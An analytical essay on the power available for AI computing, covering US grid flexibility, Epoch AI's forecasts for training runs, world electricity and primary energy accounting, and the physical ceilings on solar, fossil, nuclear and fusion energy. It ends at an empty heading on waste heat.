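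Ostrovsky writes that the grid would have room for another 76 GW if data centers used 0.25 percent less energy over a year by partly shutting down at peak times. The figure comes from a 2025 study by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, who took the hourly demand records of 22 large US grid areas and added a constant new load to each. They raised that load until the new customers would have to cut 0.25 percent of their yearly energy use to keep total demand under the area's past seasonal peaks. The new loads added up to 76 GW across all the areas. A 0.25 percent cut equals about 22 hours a year at full power, which operators would spread over more hours as partial cuts.

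The calculation assumes an area that has met a given peak once can meet the same demand in any other hour of that season. This is optimistic, because operators schedule repairs for mild weeks, when they expect low demand. The calculation also leaves out the limits of power lines inside each area, so a region may have spare capacity overall but none at the substation where someone wants to build. The 76 GW is a national total, and any one site could use only a small part of it. Supplying 76 GW nearly all year would take about 660 TWh, or 15 percent of US generation in 2025, and most of it would have to come from running gas and coal plants for more hours.

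AI data centers do not fit this arrangement easily. Ostrovsky points out that they need high, sustained power, particularly during training, and that if cutting back were easy they would already be doing it. Still, an owner would lose far less by giving up 0.25 percent of a year's computation than by waiting an extra year for a connection, and batteries or backup generators could cover some of the cuts. Regulators are gradually moving toward requiring data centers to cut back. During the July heat wave, the US Energy Department gave PJM emergency authority to order data centers to switch to their backup generators, though PJM did not need to use it.

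### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, two years on

In the best-known analysis of these limits together, published in 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Its baseline was Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. The cluster needed 27 MW, or 1,700 watts per chip including its share of the building's other power use. On the same trend, a 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, at 2×10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would then need roughly 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 GW.

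Epoch AI thought that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW by 2030, judging by plans that companies had already discussed. For several sites together it estimated 2 to 45 GW. The middle of that range came from a chain of assumptions:

- US data centers had about 40 GW of capacity and could reach 90 GW by 2030, growing 15 percent a year.
- Computing other than AI would take 60 GW of this, leaving 30 GW for AI.
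- The largest company would hold a third of the AI capacity and could put 80 percent of its share into one run, which gives 8 GW.

The wide range came from varying the growth rates and starting points. Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be possible and that power would likely be the first constraint to limit them.

The single-campus figure has held up well. The largest site today has about 1 GW of computing equipment, and the largest project that Epoch AI tracks should pass 2 GW in 2028. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling every ten months, as it has since mid-2024, it would reach about 4 GW by mid-2028. Known projects fall below that trend, so a 5 GW campus in 2030 is plausible, but a 10 GW one would be surprising.

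The multi-site estimate has proved less accurate, because it assumed too low a share for AI. Epoch AI started from 3 GW of AI capacity in North America at the end of 2023 and expected about 30 GW by 2030. By its later count, the AI chips sold worldwide needed about 30 GW by the end of 2025. If half of those chips were in the United States, the share that the 2025 white paper assumes, the country had about 15 GW after two years. Another doubling in 2026 would have reached the figure expected for 2030 four years early. Epoch AI had thought AI might have to take power from other computing, but most of the growth came from new construction.

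The white paper also raised the forecast for a single training run, to between 4 and 16 GW by 2030. One reason is that companies want to use new methods as soon as they have them, which limits how long runs can get, and a shorter run of the same size needs more power. Epoch AI had expected runs to lengthen by 20 percent a year, and now expects 10 to 20 percent. The paper does not model whether anyone could supply the power, and it warns that the upper end may not be feasible.

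A 10 GW run lasting 100 days in 2030 would perform about 2.5×10^29 FLOP by the formula used throughout these estimates, if efficiency keeps improving 40 percent a year from 10^12 FLOP per joule and the PUE is 1.3. In 2024, Epoch AI projected a run with about the same amount of computation. The 10 GW run would use about two thirds more power than that one but take a little under half the time.

### Projections for 2030

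National forecasts have risen as well. The Electric Power Research Institute now projects that data centers of every kind will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity generation by 2030. At the 2025 level of generation, that would be 400 to 750 TWh, or an average of 46 to 86 GW, compared with a little over 20 GW in 2024. In the 2025 white paper, Epoch AI called more than 50 GW of US AI capacity by 2030 plausible. In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote that AI data centers alone could demand 100 GW if the trend continued, which is close to the 120 GW that all of US industry averaged in 2025.

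The 100 GW figure is capacity, not average use. AI sites that drew 70 to 80 percent of it on average would use 70 to 80 GW. Adding about 15 GW for ordinary computing gives 85 to 95 GW, at or just above the top of the institute's range. The higher figure extends past growth, whereas the institute usually starts from announced projects. Extrapolation has been more accurate for AI so far, but at this scale each doubling needs far more turbines, transformers and permits than the last.

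The rate at which the US builds power plants gives a rough test of whether 100 GW is possible. Going from 15 GW at the end of 2025 to 100 GW at the end of 2030 means adding 17 GW of AI capacity a year, or about 14 GW of average demand. The US added about 30 GW of solar, 7 GW of wind and 6 GW of gas in 2025, which together supply around 12 GW on average at typical capacity factors. Developers planned a record 86 GW of additions for 2026, including batteries, up from 53 GW in 2025, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). If they build it all, the new plants would supply perhaps 17 GW on average. AI could reach 100 GW if it took most of the output of every new plant for five years, or if existing gas plants ran much harder. Neither is impossible, but other customers also want more electricity, and data centers already accounted for about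 half of the growth in US demand in 2025, according to the IEA.

The supply outlook for peak hours looks worse. Apart from solar, wind and batteries, the United States added less than 7 GW of generating capacity in 2025 and retired 5.5 GW, mostly coal. Owners plan to close nearly 52 GW more coal capacity by 2030. Batteries are filling part of the gap, with over 18 GW added in 2025, but they typically run down after a few hours, while heat waves last for days.

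### Does the grid bind now?

Companies that build data centers say that power supply limits them. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. A company that has spent billions of dollars on chips has little reason to leave them unused, so Microsoft is presumably not exaggerating the problem. The rush to on-site gas generation also suggests that power is a constraint.

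Others think the shortage will pass because electricity is cheap beside the hardware that uses it. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, near the highest inflation-adjusted price Americans have paid since 2000, a site drawing 1 GW all year would pay about $1.75 billion for power. Its chips and other equipment cost tens of billions. The operator can pay several times the usual price for power and barely change the cost of its computation, so Ostrovsky argues that supply will probably grow in response. Output from US plants has been flat for decades because demand was flat, so it is not evidence that the country is unable to build. Epoch AI made a similar point in 2024, estimating that a company willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could expand its supply greatly within three to five years.

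Both can be right because they consider different timescales. Money can buy turbines and panels, but it does little to shorten a permit hearing or a five-year transmission line project, and chips arrive in months. The grid severely limits an operator with hardware to install next spring, but for one planning a campus for 2031 it mostly affects the price of power. Electricity is cheap only for the AI companies. Wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76 percent in the year to early 2026, and households pay those prices too. The region's independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers, although some analysts blame faulty forecasts instead. The governor behind the Texas halt had called the state the "epicenter" of AI development a year earlier and now faces voters opposed to data centers. If anything keeps the United States well short of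 100 GW in 2030, local politics seems at least as likely a cause as a lack of generating equipment.

China has much more room. Its electricity use grew 5 percent in 2025, or about 500 TWh, an average of 57 GW. That increase was slightly more than all the world's data centers drew.

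## World electricity and world primary energy

The next tier is all the national grids combined. Customers around the world consumed about 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 3.3 TW, which is seven times what Americans bought. Power plants generated 32,132 TWh, or 3.7 TW, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The plants' own consumption and line losses account for about a tenth of this output, around 400 GW, which is about seven times what all data centers draw. A data center next to a power plant avoids the line losses but not the plant's own consumption.

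If AI used all 3.3 TW of the world's electricity, at a PUE of 1.3 and today's 10^12 FLOP per joule, it would perform 2.5×10^24 FLOP per second, nearly 120 times what its hardware does now. That would leave no electricity for anything else, so the total is a poor guide to how much AI could get soon.

### The yearly increase

World electricity consumption rose by about 800 TWh in 2025, an average of 91 GW. The IEA expects larger increases from now on. Its *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts growth of 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027, which would bring the total to 30,700 TWh. The agency expects consumption to rise by about 1,100 TWh a year from 2026 to 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. That would add an average of 125 GW each year, 50 percent more than the world typically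 added over the past decade.

This increase is a better guide than the total to how much power AI could get in the near term. To get electricity from the existing 3.3 TW, an AI company has to outbid a household or a steelworks that already uses it, or find a plant that can run for more hours. Less of the power from new plants is already committed to other users.

AI can use a small share of the world's electricity while taking a large share of the growth in supply. Its average draw rose by perhaps 12 GW in 2026, to about 28 GW, and that rise was a tenth of the forecast increase in world supply for the year. If AI's draw kept doubling annually, it would grow by 28 GW in 2027, 56 GW in 2028 and 112 GW in 2029. AI would then be using around 6 percent of the world's electricity, and its growth in 2029 would take nearly all of that year's new supply.

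Data centers compete with other users for that supply. Buildings accounted for nearly 45 percent of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, followed by industry, while transport accounted for more than 10 percent. The IEA attributes about 70 TWh of the 800 TWh increase to data centers. Air conditioning will be a strong competitor. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article about the agency's latest World Energy Outlook, that cooling should drive 40 percent of the growth in the energy services people use over the next decade.

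The increase is also in the wrong place for many AI companies. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that China will account for close to half of it. US demand should grow by nearly 2 percent a year, or about 80 TWh, adding only 9 GW of average power each year. Electricity is hard to transmit between continents, so a company that wanted a large part of the 125 GW would have to put its chips in the countries that are building the power plants.

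The 125 GW is a forecast of demand, not a physical limit, and if AI companies ordered more power, suppliers would probably build more. The IEA expects renewable output alone to grow by about 1,000 TWh a year, nearly enough to cover the whole increase in demand. Power lines may be harder to expand than power plants. More than 2,500 GW of projects, including power plants, batteries and large customers, are stuck in connection queues worldwide, and the IEA says yearly spending on grids has to rise by half from today's $400 billion by 2030. It thinks operators could connect 1,200 to 1,600 GW of the queue fairly soon, more than half of it through flexible contracts, under which a project accepts limits at busy times in exchange for an earlier connection.

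### Where 18 TW and 20 TW come from

Electricity is only part of the energy people use. The IEA puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at 655 EJ, or 20.8 TW. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, the other standard source, gives just over 600 EJ, or 19 TW. The Energy Institute, a professional body, took over the review from BP in 2023.

Many writers still put world primary energy use at 18 TW, or 568 EJ a year. The IEA says that energy demand grew by just over 1.3 percent a year over the past decade. At that rate, the IEA's total would have been 18 TW around 2015, while the Energy Institute's lower total would have passed 18 TW in the early 2020s. The 18 TW figure may therefore be old, or fairly recent but based on a narrower count. Either current total can fairly be rounded to 20 TW.

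Each estimate of world primary energy depends on how statisticians count electricity generated without burning fuel. For a coal plant, the primary energy is the heat in the coal. A wind turbine has no fuel, so statisticians have to choose how much primary energy to assign to its electricity, and they have used two main methods.

The **physical energy content** method counts energy in the first form that people can use, which is heat for a nuclear plant and electricity for a wind turbine or solar panel. The IEA uses this method. Nuclear plants generated 2,858 TWh (10.3 EJ) of electricity in 2025 but count for 31 EJ of world primary energy, because the IEA assumes that reactors turn a third of their heat into electricity. Solar output grew by 600 TWh (2.2 EJ), which is 27 percent of the 8 EJ rise in world energy demand. The IEA reports the same share for solar, so it must count solar electricity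 one for one.

The **substitution** method counts non-fossil electricity as the fossil fuel that a power plant would have burned to generate it. The Energy Institute used this method for wind and solar through its 2024 edition and dropped it in 2025, as Evans and Nam (2026) explain in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy*. Both organizations now report "total energy supply", which counts the heat from nuclear plants and the electricity from wind and solar.

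The choice matters most for wind and solar. The table shows how much primary energy each method assigns to 1,000 TWh of electricity, assuming a fossil plant efficiency of 40 percent for the substitution method and 33 percent for actual coal plants:

| Source of 1,000 TWh | Total energy supply | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 11 EJ | 11 EJ |
| Nuclear | 11 EJ | 9 EJ |
| Wind or solar | 3.6 EJ | 9 EJ |

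Hydroelectric, wind and solar plants now generate roughly 10,000 TWh a year. Going back to the substitution method would add about 50 EJ a year, or 1.6 TW, to the world primary energy total without anyone producing or using more energy.

The IEA's figure for world primary energy is about 55 EJ higher than the Energy Institute's, and different methods no longer explain the gap. Their totals for fossil fuels are close, at 522 EJ and about 517 EJ, although their coal figures differ by 13 EJ. Almost all of the gap is in other sources, which the IEA puts at about 133 EJ and the Energy Institute at about 83 EJ. The most likely explanation is that the IEA counts wood, dung and crop waste in full. This would also explain why the fossil fuel share is 80 percent in the IEA's figures and 86 percent in the Energy Institute's.

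The counting rules also make primary energy a poor ceiling, because it can fall while the electricity available to computers rises. If solar farms replaced coal plants that generate 1,000 TWh a year, the world would have as much electricity as before, but its total energy supply would fall by about 7 EJ. One reason the Energy Institute gave for changing its method is that a cleaner energy system does the same work with less primary energy.

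### Turning the other fuels into electricity

Multiplying 18 or 20 TW by FLOP per joule treats coal, oil and firewood as if they were electricity. A better estimate first excludes the energy that already goes into power plants. Coal plants burn two thirds of the world's coal, according to the IEA. For gas and oil, the amounts below assume that existing plants turn 48 percent of the energy in gas and 35 percent of the energy in oil into electricity. New plants would be more efficient, so the table assumes 40 percent for coal and oil and 55 percent for gas, which is realistic for plants that use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a second turbine.

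| EJ in 2025 | Coal | Gas | Oil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 179 | 149 | 194 | 522 |
| Already burned for electricity | 119 | 51 | 8 | 178 |
| Left over | 60 | 98 | 186 | 344 |
| Electricity from new plants | 24 | 54 | 74 | 152 |

The 152 EJ of new electricity averages 4.8 TW. At the efficiency of existing plants, the average would be about 4.2 TW. Burning the leftover biomass might add half a terawatt, though much of it is firewood and dung that poor households gather for cooking.

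If power plants converted the world's entire primary energy supply, which the IEA puts at 20.8 TW, they would generate about 9 TW of electricity, including the 3.7 TW they generate already. More than half of the energy in the fuels would be lost as heat. After the usual losses, the additional 4.8 TW would deliver about 4.3 TW to data centers, enough for 3.3×10^24 FLOP per second at today's efficiency. That is about 150 times what AI hardware does now, but only a fifth of what 20.8 TW of electricity would support.

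For AI to have those 4.3 TW, nearly everything that runs on fuel would have to stop. Cars, trucks, ships and aircraft would have no oil, homes would have no gas for boilers and stoves, and steel and cement works would have no fuel for their furnaces. The chemical industry would have to stop much of its production, because it uses oil and gas as raw materials for plastics and fertilizer.

Even a government willing to order all this would have to wait for the power plants to be built. Generating 54 EJ a year from gas takes about 2.1 TW of capacity running 80 percent of the time. The IEA reports that the world installed almost 110 GW of batteries in 2025, more than it has ever added in gas plants in a year. Even at 110 GW a year, building the gas plants alone would take about 20 years.

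A more plausible plan keeps the cars and the heating but runs them on electricity, which leaves much less for AI. If a power plant burned 1 EJ of oil that cars would have used, it would generate 0.4 EJ of electricity, of which about 0.36 EJ would reach customers. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a conventional one, according to the foreword to the Energy Institute's review by Ember, an energy think tank. Electric cars covering the same distance could therefore need up to 0.33 EJ, nearly all the electricity delivered.

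Replacing gas heating with heat pumps gives a better result. A boiler turns 1 EJ of gas into about 0.9 EJ of heat. A heat pump, which moves warmth from outdoor air into a building, delivers around three units of heat per unit of electricity, so it would need 0.3 EJ of electricity to supply the same heat. A modern gas plant could deliver 0.49 EJ of electricity from the same gas, leaving about 0.19 EJ for computers. Running the cars and heat pumps on wind or solar power would free all the fuel, but AI could use that wind and solar power directly instead.

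### Why the fuels are stocks

Coal, oil, gas and uranium supplied 553 of the IEA's 655 EJ, or 84 percent. The world is depleting these fuels at 17.5 TW. Companies could raise that rate by drilling and mining faster, and it can also fall suddenly even when reserves are unchanged. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in late February 2026 temporarily cut off nearly a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas because tankers could not get out.

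Suppose AI companies had 1,000 EJ of gas, about seven years of the world's present consumption. New plants would turn it into 550 EJ of electricity, enough to run 1 TW of data centers for 17 years or 17 TW for one year. Either way, the total is about 4×10^32 FLOP at today's computing efficiency and a PUE of 1.3, ignoring transmission losses. In practice, 17 TW of plants would cost too much to build for one year's use, so the gas would be burned over decades.

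Because chips are improving, the companies would get more computation from the gas if they burned it later. At the estimated CMOS limit of 5×10^15 FLOP per joule, the same fuel would give 5,000 times as much, but uncaptured sunlight cannot be saved for better chips. Whether waiting makes sense depends on how much the companies value early results, and AI companies' present hurry suggests that they value them a great deal.

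The energy available from the world's uranium stock depends on reactor technology. Today's reactors split less than 1 percent of mined uranium. Reactors that convert more of it into usable fuel would get many times more energy from the same mines. The IEA's 31 EJ of nuclear energy counts only the heat that existing reactors produce, so it is a poor guide to how much energy the uranium could supply.

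### What electrification does to the two tiers

Final energy is the energy that reaches users, as electricity at a socket, gasoline in a tank or gas at a boiler. Electricity makes up about 23 percent of it today, according to an IEA report described in *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035* (Das, 2026). Dividing the 28,600 TWh of electricity by 23 percent gives about 450 EJ of final energy a year, or an average of 14 TW. Much of the difference between this and the 20.8 TW of primary energy is heat lost in power plants.

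The IEA finds that technologies that already pay for themselves could raise electricity's share of final energy use to about 35 percent by 2035. In November, the COP31 climate summit in Turkey failed to adopt 35 percent as a global goal. China is at 30 percent and aims for 35 by 2030. Few other countries were above 30 percent in 2023, according to REN21, a renewable energy network.

Supplying 35 percent of today's final energy with electricity would take about 5 TW, 1.7 TW more than now. Reaching that level by 2035 would require growth of 4.3 percent a year, compared with the 3.6 percent the IEA forecasts to 2030. The requirement is actually lower, because electric motors and heat pumps do the same work with less energy, so total final energy would shrink as electricity's share rose.

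The extra 1.7 TW would have its own users. Electric cars compete with data centers for power, unlike the gasoline cars they replace, and so do heat pumps on cold evenings. Electrification may still help AI companies on balance, because factories that make transformers and solar panels for other users can also make them for data centers, and many electric cars can avoid charging at hours when a data center's demand is hard to meet.

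If the world ran entirely on wind, solar and hydroelectric power, its primary energy supply would equal its electricity generation under the IEA's counting rules. Evans reports that renewables should become the largest source of energy in the early 2040s, though in 2025 they supplied only 15 percent. Ember estimates that about two thirds of today's primary energy is lost as waste heat, so a fully electric economy could provide the same services with around 7 TW. Power for AI would add to that total and require plants that don't exist yet.

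## Sunlight reaching the Earth

Sunlight is the largest supply that new power plants could tap. The top tier is the roughly 173,000 TW that the Earth intercepts, more than 8,000 times the rate at which people use primary energy. Far less than this could become electricity, because of losses to clouds, air, oceans, forests and the panels themselves. With present technology, solar farms on land could deliver something like 900 TW, about half a percent of that total.

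### From the solar constant to 173,000 TW

The solar constant is the power that sunlight delivers to each square meter facing the Sun, at the Earth's distance and above the atmosphere. It is 1,361 watts and varies by only about 0.1 percent over the Sun's 11-year cycle. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disk with a radius of 6,371 km, so the power it intercepts is:

**1,361 W/m² × π × (6.371×10^6 m)² = 1.735×10^17 W, or about 173,000 TW**

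*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) instead multiplies the Sun's entire output by the fraction that reaches the Earth, about 4.5 parts in ten billion, and gets the same total of 5.47 million EJ a year.

The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disk, so sunlight averaged over the whole planet, day and night, is a quarter of the solar constant, or 340 W per square meter. The total of 173,000 TW already accounts for night and for sunlight arriving at an angle, so no further reduction is needed for either.

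### What is left for a solar farm

Clouds, air and dust reflect about 77 of the 340 watts back to space. The ground reflects about 23 more, consistent with the total of 100 ± 2 W in *Earth's Energy Budget Diagram* from UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research. Without clouds, the total would be 53 W. The ground's share need not reduce the sunlight available to a solar farm, because panels catch the light before it reaches the ground.

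The atmosphere also absorbs nearly 80 W/m², which leaves about 185 W/m² at the surface, or 94,000 TW in total. Scientists know these flows less precisely than the solar constant. *The global energy balance as represented in CMIP6 climate models* (Wild, 2020) compared 40 climate models and found that they often differ by 10 to 20 W/m² on a single flow. An error of that size would change the total by about a tenth at most. The location of the panels affects their output far more.

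Oceans cover 71 percent of the planet. The remaining 149 million km² of land receives about 28,000 TW of sunlight, but much of that land is unsuitable for solar farms. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), which models the placement of AI data centers, excludes protected areas, forests, wetlands, steep ground, built-up areas and, on cautious assumptions, cropland. Forests cover more than a quarter of the world's land, and crops and ice cover about a tenth each. After also subtracting protected areas and mountains, a reasonable guess is that a third of all land remains, most of which would be desert, scrub and pasture.

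Solar farms also leave gaps between rows of panels so the rows do not shade each other. If panels cover half the ground, they receive half the light, or slightly more if they tilt toward the Sun. A good panel turns about 25 percent of the light it receives into electricity under test conditions. Dust, heat and wiring reduce that by a fifth, so about 20 percent reaches the farm's output cable.

| Step | Power left | Multiple of present solar use |
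|---|---|---|
| Top of the atmosphere | 173,000 TW | 110,000 |
| After clouds and air reflect their share | 134,000 TW | 86,000 |
| After the atmosphere absorbs its share | 94,000 TW | 61,000 |
| Land only | 28,000 TW | 18,000 |
| A third of the land | 9,200 TW | 5,900 |
| Panels on half of that ground | 4,600 TW | 3,000 |
| Electricity at 20 percent | 920 TW | 3,000 |

The last column compares each step with today's solar panels. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* puts their average output at about 240 GW of electricity, from 1,200 GW of absorbed sunlight. Adding the 600 TWh growth in solar generation in 2025 raises the output to about 310 GW and the absorbed sunlight to about 1,550 GW. The column uses absorbed sunlight for every row except the last, which compares electricity with electricity.

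The least certain numbers in the table are the guess that panels could cover a third of the land and the yield of the farms, which works out at 18 W per square meter of ground. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024) uses a much lower yield of 5.4 W/m², measured at existing farms. At that yield, panels on all the world's land would generate 804 TW, and panels on a third of it only 270 TW. The measurement dates from 2018 and includes many older panels, so new farms should do better, but 900 TW may still be optimistic. Kingsmill Bond, an energy strategist, told Climate Now that the land available for solar and wind is 100 times what the world needs for all its energy. That would mean about 2,000 TW if the need is the present 20.8 TW of primary energy, or about 700 TW if it is the 7 TW that a fully electric economy might need.

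Even the low estimate far exceeds AI's current power use. Supplying the 28 GW that AI now draws would take 1,500 to 5,200 km² of solar farms, less than 0.004 percent of Earth's land. At a PUE of 1.3 and 10^12 FLOP per joule, 900 TW would support about 7×10^26 FLOP per second, roughly 30,000 times what AI hardware does today. Treating the full 173,000 TW as electricity would give a figure about 190 times higher. The 1 percent of sunlight in Epoch AI's *GATE* model comes to about 1,700 TW, nearly twice the 900 TW estimated here.

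Floating panels covering a tenth of the oceans at the same spacing would add roughly 670 TW. Carl Shulman, on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2020), cites one analyst's estimate that floating systems on inland water cost at least 10 to 15 percent extra. Systems on the open ocean would cost more because of waves and distance from shore.

### How much better panels could get

A solar cell absorbs only photons (particles of light) above a threshold energy. Photons below the threshold pass through, and any energy above it turns into heat. A lower threshold lets the cell absorb more photons but wastes more of the energy in each. At the best threshold, a cell with a single absorbing layer can convert about a third of the energy in unconcentrated sunlight into electricity, a maximum called the Shockley–Queisser limit.

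Engineers can pass that limit by stacking layers with different thresholds, so that each layer absorbs the photons it converts most efficiently. Two ideal layers could convert about 46 percent of unconcentrated sunlight, and an unlimited number could convert about 68 percent. Shulman quotes higher limits, 50 percent for two layers and 86.8 percent for an unlimited number, but these are for sunlight concentrated by mirrors or lenses, which requires a clear sky and equipment that follows the Sun. When Shulman wrote, laboratory cells with six layers had reached 39.2 percent without concentration and over 47 percent with it.

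Perfect panels would therefore produce less than three times the electricity of today's good ones, or about 2,500 TW from the farms in the table. Laying panels flat with no gaps could at most double the output of the same land. These gains cannot raise output to 173,000 TW, because most of the loss happens before the light reaches a panel.

### Two ceilings, ten times apart

One of the best-known estimates of the upper limit comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. In its paper on physical limits, Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture by about 3,000 times. Damon Binder, a physicist by training, gives a lower figure in his series on how fast an economy run by AI and robots could grow. He estimates that panels on all the world's land would produce about 6,000 TW, or roughly 300 times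 present energy use.

Binder's panel is a thin plastic film that machines would roll out across the ground and staple down. It would receive an average of 200 W/m² of sunlight, convert 25 percent of that and lose a fifth of the output, leaving 40 W/m². Multiplying by Earth's land area of 149 million km² gives the 6,000 TW. *Galactic-Scale Energy*, a 2011 post by the physicist Tom Murphy on the blog Do the Math, reached a similar 7,000 TW by assuming 20 percent efficiency on all land. Murphy called that 600 times present use, which he took to be 12 TW.

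If Davidson and colleagues mean energy of all kinds, at 18 TW, their multiple comes to 54,000 TW. That is 31 percent of all the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, which suggests a panel efficiency of about 30 percent and no deduction for oceans, clouds or air. The gap then breaks down like this:

| | 3,000 times | Binder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | whole planet, 510 million km² | all land, 149 million km² | 3.4 |
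| Sunlight per square meter | 340 W | 200 W | 1.7 |
| Share turned into electricity | 31 percent | 20 percent | 1.6 |
| Electricity | 54,000 TW | 6,000 TW | 9 |

The multiple is also consistent with a baseline of world electricity. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) takes the sunlight hitting the Earth as 200,000 TW and supposes that robots could use 5 percent of it, or 10,000 TW. That is about 3,000 times the world's electricity, and the paper on physical limits does start from AI's share of electricity. On this reading, the two ceilings differ by less than a factor of two, and the rest of the gap comes from dividing by 3.4 TW instead of 18 or 20 TW.

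The first reading fits the wording better, since Davidson and Hadshar describe the room for growth as three to four orders of magnitude in world *energy* use. But it is much harder to defend as a physical ceiling. Panels would have to cover every ocean and ice sheet and convert 57 percent of the light that reaches the surface, and the conversion limit for ordinary sunlight is 68 percent.

Shulman's upper limit lies between the two, at more than 1,000 times present use for panels over most of the Earth, including the oceans. Shulman divides incoming sunlight by four to account for clouds, air and the angle of the Earth. This reduction seems too large, since the 173,000 TW figure already accounts for the angle and the atmosphere removes a little under half. Panels covering the whole Earth would produce about 28,000 TW, or 1,400 times present use, if they converted the 94,000 TW that reaches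 the surface at the 30 percent efficiency Shulman expects.

All three ceilings leave out other uses of the surface. People already use sunlight mainly through crops, and panels everywhere would leave no sunlight for farms or wild plants. Dark panels on ice or snow would also warm the planet, as Shulman notes. The 6,000 TW figure is calculated correctly for full land cover, but an estimate of the solar power people might accept should be several times lower.

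### Materials

Binder also calculated how much of each element the system, including its cables, power converters and batteries, would need at four sizes. Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably now. The last column shows reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Million tonnes | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
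| Cesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

At 18 TW, about as much power as people use now, no element runs short. Cesium and iodine run short before 100 TW. Both are in perovskites, the light-absorbing crystals in Binder's panel. Companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher price, and Binder expects that designers could make perovskites without cesium. Binder expects tin to run short near 1,000 TW, but titanium dioxide can often replace it in the layers that carry current out of the cell.

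Binder writes that copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the land, but the table implies an earlier limit. Copper resources, which include deposits too poor to mine today, total 1,500 million tonnes, enough for 1,700 TW, or panels on a little over a quarter of the land. New discoveries could raise that limit, and aluminum can replace copper in many cables, as it already does in Binder's long-distance lines. Nickel, which Binder does not discuss as a limit, runs short before copper does. Most of it goes into the batteries, so a different battery would reduce the need.

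Ordinary silicon panels need no cesium or iodine, and silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust. Binder prefers the film because it needs so little material that it could generate as much energy as was used to make it within days, while silicon panels take about a year. This difference affects how fast solar power could grow much more than how large it could eventually become.

The film's short life is a bigger problem for the table than any single element. Binder designs every part to last one year, reasoning that an economy doubling every few months would soon replace it anyway. Once growth slowed near the ceiling, operators would have to replace the whole system every year. Unless they recycled nearly everything, they would need the table's tonnages again each year. Sturdier panels would avoid this but use more material at the start.

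### Sources other than panels

Wind and hydroelectric power also come from sunlight, because the Sun drives the weather, so Nachtrieb and Smith count all renewables as solar. Only about 1 percent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs becomes wind, or roughly 1,000 TW at all heights over the whole planet. Turbines could capture only part of this before they slowed the wind. Plants capture about 140 TW. Even the most efficient plants store only 3 to 6 percent of the light at their peak, so a solar farm gets far more energy from the same land.

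Geothermal heat does not depend on the Sun. About 47 TW flows up from the Earth's interior, and power plants that turned 10 to 15 percent of it into electricity would generate 5 to 7 TW. Engineers could draw heat from hot rock faster than the interior replaces it, but that would deplete the stored heat.

Nachtrieb and Smith estimate the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium resources at about 644,000 EJ, nine tenths of it coal. Power plants generating 900 TW would use this up in about ten years. The total includes only 5,600 EJ from uranium, the amount that today's reactors could extract. Reactors that split most of the uranium could extract about 100 times more energy from it, and seawater holds some 400 times as much uranium as the resources on land. Such reactors, using uranium from both land and seawater, could supply 900 TW for around 3,000 years, but nobody has extracted uranium from seawater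 on an industrial scale.

Fusion has by far the largest fuel supply. Every cubic meter of seawater contains 33 grams of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Nachtrieb and Smith multiply this by the volume of the oceans to get 2.27×10^19 moles, and by 694 billion joules per mole to get 15.8 trillion EJ. That equals all the sunlight the Earth intercepts in 2.9 million years. The total includes energy from burning the helium-3 that deuterium fusion produces, and would be about 30 percent lower without it. Most fusion companies plan to start with an easier reaction, between deuterium and tritium. Tritium is so rare in nature that they would have to make it from lithium, so their fuel would depend on the lithium supply.

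Nachtrieb and Smith stress that even this stock of deuterium is finite. They calculate that energy demand growing 15 percent a year would exhaust it in about 150 years, and growing 3 percent a year in about 680. The algebra is right, but 15 percent is a recent growth rate for data centers, and the calculation applies it to all human energy use. At 15 percent growth, people would be using energy at more than 400,000 times the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth in the last year before the deuterium ran out, which is impossible. They themselves estimate that, at the same growth rate, waste heat would bring the planet's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years.

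Fusion could in principle supply more power than all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and so could fission for a time. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that a planet generating much more energy than it receives from the Sun would become uninhabitable. The Earth's ability to shed heat would therefore limit both sources long before their fuel supply did.

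## Waste heat and computing in orbit

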